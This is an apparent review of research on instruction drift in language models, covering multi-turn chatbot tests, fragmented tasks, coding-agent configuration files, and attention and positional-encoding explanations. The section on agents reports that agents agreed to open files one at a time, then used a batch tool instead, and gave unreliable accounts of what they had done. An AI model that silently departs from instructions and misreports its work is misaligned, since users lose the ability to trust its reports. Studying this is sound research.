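Both studies in the previous section put the rule in a user's message, but developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt. Instruction drift is the researchers' term for when a model follows a standing instruction less closely as a conversation goes on. Early chatbots showed it within eight exchanges, and a benchmark from May 2026 still found a clear decline over fifty turns. It is less clear that distance causes the decline. In agents, the task and the wording of the instruction have affected compliance much more than the instruction's position.

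### Two chatbots with different instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be joyful about everything. The copy playing the user opened with a question, such as what the other thought of celebrity culture, and the two talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round.

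To test a round, the researchers replaced the user's message in that round of the transcript with a fixed probe question and had the other copy answer it. For the French rule, the probe asked what to do in London as a tourist. The new answer wasn't added to the conversation, so testing one round couldn't affect the next.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds: multiple-choice replies, a character to play, a format for the answer, facts to remember, and a language to use. Each prompt has its own program that scores replies from 0 to 1. For a prompt that requires French, the score is the probability that a language detector assigns to French. Some probes make the rule harder to follow, such as one that asks a chatbot told to be joyful to describe its most disappointing experience. Programs do all the scoring, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement, unlike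 those of many newer benchmarks.

In 200 conversations between copies of Llama-2-70B-chat, adherence to the system prompt declined over eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its adherence still fell by 10%. The distance between the system prompt and the later turns was short by current standards, since Llama 2's context window is 4,096 tokens.

The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. Li and colleagues measured this by asking it the partner's probe question. The copy must have picked up the behaviour from messages the partner wrote under that instruction, much as the models in VerIFY picked up unstated rules from earlier replies. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may add to drift, because training rewards models for responses that the context seems to call for.

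Li and colleagues repeated the test with a partner that had no system prompt, and concluded that the partner's competing instruction wasn't responsible for the drift. But a partner without instructions still writes in English, and each of its messages is a counterexample to a rule about replying in French, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of what the partner writes.

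### Attention falls between turns

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt fell as the conversation grew. They measured the prompt's share of attention, π, by adding up the attention weights on its tokens. In 12 conversations with Llama-2-7B, the share stayed almost flat while the model wrote each reply, then dropped sharply before the next.

The flat stretches during the model's own replies suggest that text from the other speaker draws attention away from the system prompt in a way that the model's own text doesn't. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token system prompt would get 10% of it in a 500-token context and 5% in a 1,000-token context, and the share would fall just as steadily during the model's replies.

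Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. They prove, for a simplified model, that if the system prompt's arrows lie in a narrow cone, the arrows of generated tokens stay in or near it. A user's text can point in other directions, which widens the cone. However, the proof assumes that the attention layers keep arrows inside the cone, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It also doesn't cover how much attention each token gets. Finally, the result that the arrows of random user tokens eventually fill the whole space is only guaranteed after about 33,000 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model, eight times its context window.

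The measurement comes from only one attention head (one of many attention calculations that run in parallel) in a model a tenth the size of the one that drifted. Training on human feedback raised the system prompt's share of attention in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't stop that share from falling. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together.

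### Forcing more attention onto the prompt

To test the idea further, they developed split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is a number between 0 and 1. It rescales the weights in every attention calculation:

weight on a system prompt token × π^k / π

weight on any other token × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

The weights still sum to one, and the tokens within each group keep their relative weights. Setting k to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values have a stronger effect. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The adjusted share still falls over a conversation, but more slowly. In this example, it halves when the original share drops to a quarter of its earlier value.

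Li and colleagues compared this with two other methods on Llama-2-70B-chat. One inserted the system prompt again before some or all of the user's messages, hidden from the user. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

log p(new) = log p(without) + α × (log p(with) − log p(without))

where α is at least 1 and larger values strengthen the effect.

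Every method that improved adherence also lowered accuracy on MMLU questions asked partway through the conversation. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its system prompt as the other two methods did. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly after that. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation, but repetition did better later, when drift is the bigger problem. In VerIFY, by contrast, repetition helped about equally at 10 and 50 turns. Li and colleagues used only five system prompts for this comparison, so small differences between the methods may not hold for other prompts.

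Some of the loss on MMLU may come from the model following the system prompt more closely. A model that sticks more firmly to a character or an unusual answer format could score worse on a multiple-choice test even if its abilities are unchanged. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from real damage to the model's abilities.

Results with split-softmax show that more attention to the system prompt can improve adherence. They don't show that falling attention caused the drift, because extra attention could help even if the drift had another cause.

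Li and colleagues ultimately blame a mismatch between training, which mostly uses single exchanges, and use in long conversations. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, provides some support for this. The method was first trained on single replies, and its effect weakened over a ten-turn conversation, to a score of 0.75 at the last turn. A second version, trained the same way except that one to four unrelated turns preceded half of the requests, scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns.

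### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Models also do badly in conversations when they receive an instruction piece by piece. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Performance fell by about 30%, according to a summary in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Laban and colleagues found that the models guessed at the missing details early on and then stuck to their guesses. The result resembles drift, except that a drifting model has the whole instruction from the start and gradually stops following it.

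Liu and colleagues repeated the test with newer models on four kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions and solving maths problems. They also put the pieces in a logical order, where the original study had shuffled them. They then added a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request and passes it to the model doing the task. The table shows average scores over the four tasks:

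| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the complete instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss over many turns. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation, its score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. Summarising the conversation instead raised it only to 54.7. The mediator, by contrast, recovered about 60% of the loss in all three models.

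Liu and colleagues conclude that models misread what users want, and that larger models can't solve this because the conversation lacks the necessary information. The second claim doesn't fit their own test, in which the pieces given by the last turn contain everything in the original instruction. The mediator works from the same conversation, though it also gets rules learned from five past examples per task. They also argue that the relative loss is about 60% for all models, but in their new results it ranges from 36% to 47%. The 60% seems closer to the share of the score that models keep.

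Besides changing the model's understanding of the user, the mediator gathers all the requirements in one place, right before the answer, and removes the model's own earlier attempts from the context. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* traced most multi-turn failures to such attempts, so removing them could account for much of the gain. The experiment doesn't separate the three effects.

### Does drift level off?

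Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift stops growing and settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen 2 7B, in two kinds of conversation. In one, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user made increasingly incompatible requests. In the other, the model played a customer with a set goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

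They measured drift as the difference between the model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, using KL divergence:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a possible continuation y, and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. The value is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For each turn, Dongre and colleagues compared D with its change by the next turn and fitted a line:

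change in D = a + bD

A negative b means that high values of D tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The researchers interpret this as a force that pulls the model back to an equilibrium at D = −a/b.

But random variation around a fixed average gives a negative b too. If one value is unusually high by chance, the next will probably be lower. When the values at different turns are unrelated, b is −1 on average and the line explains about half of the variation in the changes. The published results for the rewriting task are mostly close to that:

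| Model | Reminders | b | Estimated equilibrium | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 1.8 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | 14.8 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | 15.7 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | 20.4 | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | 17.6 | 54% |

The last row is inconsistent with a stable level, because with b at −2.444, each deviation from the equilibrium would switch sign and grow by 44% at the next turn. This is probably noise, since eight turns give only seven changes, and the published rank correlations are all values that seven points can produce. Reminders also raised the estimated level for Llama-3.1-70B, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent fall.

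Reminders worked better in the customer conversations, where they reduced the divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an AI judge's scores by 16% to 27%. This is reasonable evidence that restating a goal helps, whether or not the idea of an equilibrium is right.

A flat divergence doesn't necessarily mean steady compliance, either. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the tested model, so if both drifted in the same way, the difference between them wouldn't grow. Dongre and colleagues' results therefore show only that these models didn't move steadily away from GPT-4.1 over about ten turns. In tests that check the rule itself, compliance declined over longer conversations, including between 10 and 50 turns in VerIFY. Drift may well slow down at some point, since each new turn is a smaller fraction of a longer conversation.

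### Agents that agree and then take a shortcut

An agent's context fills up with file contents, search results and other tool output as well as messages. Instructions can also be in more places, including the descriptions of what each tool does.

In the main example from *The Compliance Gap*, the user wants the agent to open 50 files one at a time, but the agent also has a tool that processes them in one batch. The experiments scored compliance from the log of tool calls because the agent's own account was unreliable. In all ten sessions with the plainest wording of the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then used the batch tool.

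The comparison of four placements used 192 sessions. Compliance ranged from 26% for a tool's description to 65% for repetition, with the system prompt and the user's message in between. If the sessions were divided equally, each placement had 48, so the gap between the highest and lowest is too large to be due to chance.

The study didn't vary the number of tokens between the instruction and the agent's action, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of distance. A tool description also has less authority than a system prompt or a user's message, and models may treat it as information rather than as an order. Repetition also increases the number of copies of the instruction.

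Placement explained 8.9% of the variation in compliance, while the wording of the request explained 35.8%. With the plainest wording, none of the six models opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Averaged over the models, the published results show compliance rising to 61% when the user claimed to be a senior auditor, 66% when the user forbade batch reading, and 75% when the user mentioned a deadline the next day. Strangely, the deadline worked better than the explicit ban, which had no effect on GPT-4o.

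The fourfold difference between wording and placement is specific to this experiment. A factor explains more variation when researchers test more extreme versions of it, and one of the wordings here produced no compliance. A test with tool descriptions thousands of tokens away, or with four similar wordings, could give a very different ratio.

Other results suggest that these agents hadn't lost the instruction. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%, though partly because the agents then had no alternative. A single correction fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions that tested it, and reminders that a program sends only after a lapse are based on the same idea. Compliance also depended heavily on the task. When told to, agents recorded reasons for their decisions 97% of the time, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, even though that task had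 no batch tool. The study's explanation is that training rewards the final text and not the steps behind it. The models tested date from around 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may be different now.

### Rules in a coding agent's configuration file

Coding agents usually start a session by reading a configuration file that holds the project's standing rules and works much like a system prompt. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the layout of this file matters, using 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The test rule required the agent to begin every new or modified function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, the agent wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions, so every instance must be a response to the rule.

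Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often it followed the rule:

| What McMillan varied | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file, in lines | 25 / 100 / 250 / 500 | 60.0% / 65.2% / 67.7% / 64.0% |
| Line with the rule, in a 250-line file | 2 / 63 / 128 / 187 / 250 | 67.7% / 63.2% / 64.0% / 64.0% / 61.8% |
| Number of configuration files | 1 / 2 / 4 | 67.7% / 68.2% / 61.7% |
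| Contradictory rule in a second file | absent / present | 63.7% / 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For file length and contradictory rules, a further analysis favoured no effect over an effect by at least ten to one. The results for position and number of files are less conclusive, but they rule out differences of more than about 6 points.

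The null result for position is only weak evidence about long distances. A 250-line file is probably only a few thousand tokens, and moving a rule from the top to the bottom brings it closer to the agent's work by at most that much. The code and tool output that accumulate during a session can easily be longer.

During a session, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% on average with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, compliance would fall from 70% to about 57% after ten functions. Compliance also fell during sessions with Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

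Later functions are further from the configuration file, so this could be a distance effect. But the details don't fit that explanation well:

- The decline depended on the task. It was 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard and 4.5% when it reorganised a sidebar. There was no overall decline when it added a login system, although that task involved just as many functions.
- It also depended on the type of file. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, while pages and layouts stayed consistently high.
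- Much of the decline came early, and when the agent missed the comment, the first omission was typically at the fourth function.

The functions the agent had already written without the comment may also have served as bad examples, but McMillan didn't test this by varying the agent's earlier code. The sidebar task had the lowest compliance overall, at 45%. It was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code, and that code contained no such comments.

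### Retention in newer models

Opus 4.7, the newest model in McMillan's study, followed the rule in 82% of functions, compared with 68% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55% for Opus 4.6 with the same file. It did equally well with the rule in the middle of the file and a contradictory rule in another file. But its compliance fell faster over a session than theirs. It ran on a newer version of Claude Code that lets the model reason before acting, so it isn't clear how much of either difference comes from the model itself. In a quarter of its sessions, it asked a question instead of writing any code.

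*SEQUOR* compares 11 models, although its rules come from the user and not from a system prompt. Average accuracy fell by 26% over 50 turns when the models had one rule from the first turn, and by 38% when they had three. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost 25% with three rules.

In another version, the user gave one rule at the start and added the second and third later, five or ten turns apart. Once all three were in force, the models did worse than when they received all three in the first turn. If distance weakened the rules, the models should have done better, because two of the three rules were now closer to the reply. The models may have copied their earlier replies, which followed only the first one or two rules. They may also have taken a new rule as a replacement for the old one.

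In the most varied version, the user added and replaced rules at random, so no active rule was more than 15 turns old and none fell outside the context window. Accuracy still dropped by 27% on average between the first turn and the last, about as much as with a single rule that was 49 turns old by the end. Some of this drop must come from having up to three rules at once. But if the age of a rule were the main problem, limiting it to 15 turns should have helped more.

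## Why distance could weaken an instruction inside the model

Experiments so far have given conflicting results on the effect of distance. Moving a task description next to the last question of a long quiz raised accuracy a lot, yet in *SEQUOR* compliance fell about as much with rules at most 15 turns old as with a rule that was 49 turns old. There are three main explanations for why a model might follow a distant instruction less reliably. Added text may draw attention away from the instruction, the way models encode position may weaken the link between distant tokens, or training may include few instructions that are far from their inputs. Only the last two predict that distance itself has an effect. Each explanation has some support, mostly from small models or from tasks other than following instructions.

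### More tokens sharing the same attention

Dilution follows from the attention formula in the first section. Suppose an instruction has P tokens, the context has n other tokens, and every instruction token scores D higher than every other token. The instruction's share of attention is then

share = P·exp(D) / (P·exp(D) + n)

For an instruction of 100 tokens, this gives:

| Other tokens | Share, D = 0 | Share, D = 2 | Share, D = 4 | D needed for a 50% share |
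|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 45% | 86% | 2.2 |
| 9,900 | 1% | 7% | 36% | 4.6 |
| 99,900 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 6.9 |

A score advantage delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. Solving the formula for D gives

D = ln(n/P) + ln(share / (1 − share))

so keeping any fixed share requires D to grow with the logarithm of n, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) contains a proof of the same result, and proposes replacing the usual formula with one that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

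Models have room for large score advantages. In the early layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports a typical gap of 17 to 18 between the highest and lowest attention scores that a token gives. A 100-token instruction among a million other tokens would need an advantage of only 9.2 to get half of the attention. The advantage over typical tokens is smaller than the gap between extremes, but a model could still avoid dilution at these lengths if it learned to score instructions highly enough.

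Some designs widen the gaps between attention scores as the prompt gets longer, by multiplying all scores by a factor that rises with length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen among the models that use log n, where n is the number of tokens. In the paper's simplified model, every token spreads its attention evenly if the factor is too small, while each token attends only to itself if the factor is too large. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top, so log n isn't always right.

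This also means that some added text draws much more attention away from an instruction than other text does. If a 100-token instruction has an advantage of 6 over ordinary filler, 9,900 tokens of filler leave it with 80% of the attention. Adding a second 100-token instruction that scores equally high cuts its share to 45%. Dilution could therefore help explain why compliance falls as the number of rules rises, even when the rules take up little space.

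### Length without distance

The dilution formula doesn't include position. When the model writes its answer, it can attend to the whole prompt, so the instruction's share of attention is the same wherever it appears. While the model processes an input, it can attend only to earlier text, but filler before the instruction dilutes it as much as filler between the instruction and the input. Dilution therefore predicts that moving an instruction closer to its input has no effect if the same text still comes before the input.

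Hankache and colleagues' results contradict this, because Gemini 1.5 Flash did far better when the task description was only in the last message than when it was only at the top, although the amount of text and the number of copies hardly changed. In *SEQUOR*, a new rule also worked about as well after 40 turns as a rule in the first turn, although the context contained far more text by then.

Dilution better explains why repetition helped more as length grew in LongIns. If a prompt contains the teacher's 40-token rule and 14,200 tokens of questions, and all tokens get equal scores, one copy of the rule gets 0.28% of the attention and 200 copies get 36%. The single copy's share falls as the exam grows, but the repeated copies' share stays the same because each new question brings a new copy. By the same calculation, however, a single extra copy raises the share only to 0.56%, so dilution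 does not easily explain why one extra copy recovered most of the lost accuracy in the quiz conversations.

A small share of attention may also be enough for some tasks. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in very large collections to dilution. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect recall of facts over many turns of conversation, although the instruction's share of attention presumably fell there too. Recalling a fact is easier than applying a rule, so this result shows only that dilution doesn't always cause failure.

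### What rotary encodings do with distance

Distance could matter if a token's score depends on how far away it is, which would make D in the dilution formula shrink with distance. Many current models encode position with rotary embeddings, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. The method works as follows:

1. For each token, the model computes a query, which it uses when that token attends to others, and a key, which it uses when others attend to that token. Both are lists of numbers.
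2. It splits each list into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface.
3. It turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the original version, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.
4. It compares the query's arrows with the key's arrows. Each has turned according to its own position, so only the difference between the positions affects the result.

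If r is the distance between the tokens, the score is, up to a constant factor,

score = Σ aₖ · cos(φₖ + r·gₖ)

where aₖ is the product of the two arrows' lengths in pair k, φₖ is the angle between them before turning, and gₖ is the speed at which the pair turns.

The argument that this favours nearby tokens starts with arrows that point in the same direction, so every φₖ is zero. At distance zero, every cosine is 1 and the score is at its maximum. As the distance grows, the cosines take different values and partly cancel. Su and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of the score that tends to fall with distance, and consider this desirable because distant words usually have less to do with each other. But the score itself may not fall, since it may be well below the limit to begin with.

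In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues dispute that this decay explains how trained models behave. Arrows that start out pointing in different directions can line up as they turn, so for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. If queries and keys are random with an average of zero, the expected score is zero at every distance.

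They also examined Gemma 7B, a model from 2024. Its longest arrows, which can affect the score most, were generally in the slow pairs. The fast pairs mattered mainly in a few attention heads that attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token. A slow pair's contribution to the score barely changes over ordinary distances. The slowest pair turns by 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, which lowers a cosine of 1 to 0.995. Over 10,000 tokens it turns by 1 radian and the cosine falls to 0.54. Llama 3 slows this pair by a factor of about 50, which makes the loss at that distance negligible.

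*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) supports the older view by proving that rotary encodings favour nearby tokens on average. The two results can both be true because they rest on different assumptions. If queries and keys are independent, their average score can depend on distance only if each tends to point in some preferred direction. The other proof uses random vectors that have no preferred direction.

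Even if a single layer favours nearby tokens, the whole model may not. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that rotary encodings cause a mild decay within a layer, but that the influence of early tokens grows over several layers and works against this decay, because every later token can attend to the early ones and pass their information on. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues measured attention in trained models and found that it decayed only over short distances and was highest at the two ends of the text. That would favour an instruction at the very start, which would be the worst position if distance alone weakened it.

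Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as the context grows, rotary attention eventually stops favouring near tokens over much farther ones, and that a key which gets more attention than another at one position may get less at a different position. In very long contexts, an instruction could therefore get more attention than irrelevant text at some distances and less at others, in a way that may be hard to predict. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* describes a more regular loss, in which the preference for similar tokens over random ones fades with distance. This corresponds to a fall in D in the dilution formula. If D drops from 2 to 1 for a 100-token instruction among 9,900 other tokens, the instruction's share of attention falls from 7% to under 3%.

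The best evidence that position encoding affects performance comes from changing it in trained models. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, rescaled the fast pairs without further training, and accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B. These are the largest gains across 49 task settings, so typical gains must be smaller. The tasks also tested long-context reasoning and retrieval in general. The masked-filler experiment provides further evidence, because a gap in the position numbers lowered accuracy even though the model could not attend to any extra text.

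### What training contains

A model may also follow distant instructions badly because its training data included few examples of them. Public collections of training tasks such as Super-NaturalInstructions mostly pair a short description with one short input. Companies rarely publish the training data for their commercial models, so we don't know how often that data includes an instruction 20,000 tokens from its input, or a rule that stays in force for 50 turns.

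If training is the cause, compliance should be better at the distances and layouts common in training than at others. Two models with the same architecture could then differ greatly in compliance. Training on long texts wouldn't guarantee compliance over long distances, since a model can train on whole books but few long conversations with a standing rule. In VerIFY, compliance fell in conversations of under 5,000 tokens, which fit easily into the context windows of all four models.

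*DIAL* provides some direct evidence for this explanation. The effect of a method for strengthening instructions no longer faded over ten turns when the method's training included unrelated earlier turns. Only the training examples differed, so they must have caused the improvement, but they were used to train an add-on rather than the model itself.

According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, the distances between related words in the training data determine which rotation speeds a model relies on in its rotary encodings. Developers can extend a model to longer texts by slowing all the rotations, which works when the distances between related words grow roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Natural language approximately meets this condition, but a standing instruction may not. As a conversation continues, the system prompt gets further from each new message, while each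 message stays just as close to the one it answers. Slower rotations could therefore help the model connect a new message to the system prompt but make it less precise in connecting that message to the one it answers.

Models can break down altogether on prompts longer than those they were trained on. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* traces this to damaged attention sinks, tokens that absorb attention when a head has nothing useful to attend to. Such a failure would affect far more than instructions, so it should still appear when the same question is asked with the instruction close by.

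### How fast the trace of a prompt fades

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, by Shuyang Xiang (October 2026), gives the mathematical version of the dilution argument and the most detailed measurements. The title refers to black holes, which retain only a few properties of the matter that formed them.

Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same text, and compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, in the shared text. Any difference had to come from the prompts, which were mostly a sentence long and differed by one word, in phrasing, in language or completely. Xiang used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Wikipedia passages of up to about 2,000 tokens.

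The difference between the hidden states shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens after the prompt. Beyond the first few layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. With α = 0.6, doubling t leaves 66% of the difference, and multiplying t by ten leaves 25%. In the smallest model, the difference shrank at almost the same rate whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed by one word, so a larger initial difference didn't fade more slowly.

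If the model got information about the prompt only by attending to it directly, and spread its attention evenly, the difference would eventually shrink as 1/t. It shrinks more slowly partly because later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, which Xiang calls relay. In an untrained copy of the smallest model, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the remaining difference beyond the first layer. Training weakened relay, so the difference shrank faster in trained models than in untrained ones, whose α was only 0.2 to 0.5.

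The theorem sets an upper limit on the difference in the last layer:

difference ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

Here P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. The 1/t comes from dilution, and the logarithms come from relay, which can add one factor of ln t in each layer after the first. The proof assumes that attention scores stay within fixed limits, which the architecture guarantees, and that activations never get too close to zero before the model normalises them. Xiang checked the second assumption on the texts in the study but didn't prove it in general. The theorem doesn't cover models that scale their scores with log n or attend only to a window of recent text.

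Xiang states that the limit is uninformative at the lengths measured, because C is enormous in trained models. It becomes informative only when t is much larger than P·exp(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. For a 28-token prompt and a gap of 17, that product is about 680 million tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7.

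These measurements are also an uncertain guide to instructions. A passage from Wikipedia is unrelated to the prompt before it, so a model may ignore the prompt because it doesn't help predict the passage. However, a preliminary test gave similar exponents for text the model had generated from the prompt. All the exponents come from models without instruction training, and Xiang leaves open whether training on dialogue changes the rate. The prompt also always came first, so its distance from the current token grew with the length of the text, and the measurements can't separate the effects of distance and length.

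To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores by s·ln(t/P), where t is the number of tokens so far. With s = 1, this exactly cancels dilution if attention is otherwise even. In the last measured layer of the smallest trained model, the boost lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25. Applying the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53. Boosting the prompt raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 16%, compared with 10% for the other text. A version tuned separately for each attention head stopped the fading almost completely but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

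Xiang's conclusion that dilution is necessary for the fading seems too strong. Extra attention to the prompt would probably preserve its trace whatever made it fade, and the split-softmax results have the same problem. The untrained models are better evidence. They have learned nothing and attend almost evenly to everything, yet the trace still fades, so dilution alone is enough to cause fading. It is less clear how much dilution contributes in a trained model.

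### Keeping a model in French

Xiang also tested an actual instruction, a system prompt requiring answers only in French, on the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In single replies of 2,048 tokens, a boost with s = 0.5 raised the share written entirely in French from 31% to 94% for the smaller model. Various boosts raised the larger model's share from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

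The larger model then wrote stories over eight turns while the user asked for each new chapter in English. A boost that grew with the length of the conversation had no clear advantage over a constant one, although it should work better, especially in late turns, if dilution is the problem. Without a boost, 25 of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. With growing boosts of two strengths, 27 and 29 of 32 did, compared with 27 and 28 for constant boosts of the same average strength. None of these differences is statistically significant. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from extra attention to the instruction rather than from how the boost changes with length.

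However, the comparison could hardly have detected a difference, because the two kinds of boost were quite similar. The growing boost multiplies the weight on the prompt by (t/P)^s, and the stronger version used s = 0.25. If the conversation became eight times longer, the multiplier would rise by only 68%, whereas cancelling dilution would take an eightfold rise. Neither kind of boost therefore came close to keeping the instruction's share constant.

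Answering in French is also an unusually durable instruction because every French sentence is a cue to write the next one in French. In another of Xiang's tests, models generated text freely from two prompts, and a simple classifier was applied to short stretches of it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, but not a changed detail, a paraphrase or a difference in genre. The teacher's rule about units leaves no such trace in the text until an answer breaks it. Following an instruction that applies only occasionally may therefore depend much more on the model's access to the original wording.

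The boost also had an unwanted effect. When the larger model had to keep writing to a fixed length, the share of outputs containing text about the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this text was filler after the story had ended.

### Why attention weights can mislead

The amount of attention an instruction receives is not a reliable measure of its influence, partly because of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Sinks usually form at the first token, which in a text model may belong to the system prompt. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a study of models that listen and speak at the same time, a fixed token at the start received about 32% of all attention at the beginning of the conversation and more later.

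Suppose a system prompt receives 33% of the attention, with 30 points going to a sink and 3 to the words of the instruction. If attention to those words falls by 90%, the total drops only from 33% to 30.3%. A researcher looking only at the total would miss nearly all of the loss. In Xiang's smallest model, attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's trace faded only during a short phase of training. Before that phase, this measure did not capture relay, and afterwards sinks dominated the attention weights.

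Relay causes the opposite error, where low attention to a rule is mistaken for a sign that the model is ignoring it. A rule at the start can affect how the model represents each question, and the answer can then draw on those representations without attending much to the rule. Attention weights can also mislead on their own. Attention multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and sums the results, so a token with a high weight adds little if its vector is small. Finally, averages over attention heads can hide one head that accounts for most of the rule's effect on the answer.

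### Interventions that could identify the cause

Better evidence comes from changing one part of the process and checking whether the model still follows the instruction. The explanations make different predictions for some changes:

| Change | Dilution | Position encoding | Training habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move filler from between the rule and the input to before the rule | No effect | Compliance changes, and improves if near tokens score higher | Compliance improves if training mostly had nearby instructions |
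| Add a gap in position numbers but no text | No effect | Compliance changes | Compliance falls if the gap is unlike anything in training |
| Train on instructions further from their inputs | Helps if the model learns to score instructions higher | Helps if the model learns to rely on slower rotations | Compliance improves at those distances |

The last row doesn't separate the explanations well, because training can compensate for a weakness it didn't cause. The first two rows need no new training and would be a better place to start.

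Lowering attention to the instruction would be more informative than raising it, because raising it can improve compliance regardless of what caused the loss. A researcher could take a short prompt that the model handles well and reduce the instruction's share of attention to the level found in a long prompt. If compliance falls as far as it does in the long prompt, the lower share is enough to explain the loss. If compliance barely falls, something else in the long prompt causes the loss. A control should reduce attention to an unrelated passage of the same length, since any interference of this kind can worsen a model's output.

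Blocking attention between particular tokens could show which of the two distances matters. One test would stop the input's tokens from attending to the instruction while still letting the answer's tokens do so, and a second would do the reverse. Ok and Lee used this method to show why answer options need to come after the passage. With instructions, a large drop in performance in the first test would mean that the model has to apply the rule while it processes the input, so the instruction-to-input distance would be the one that matters.

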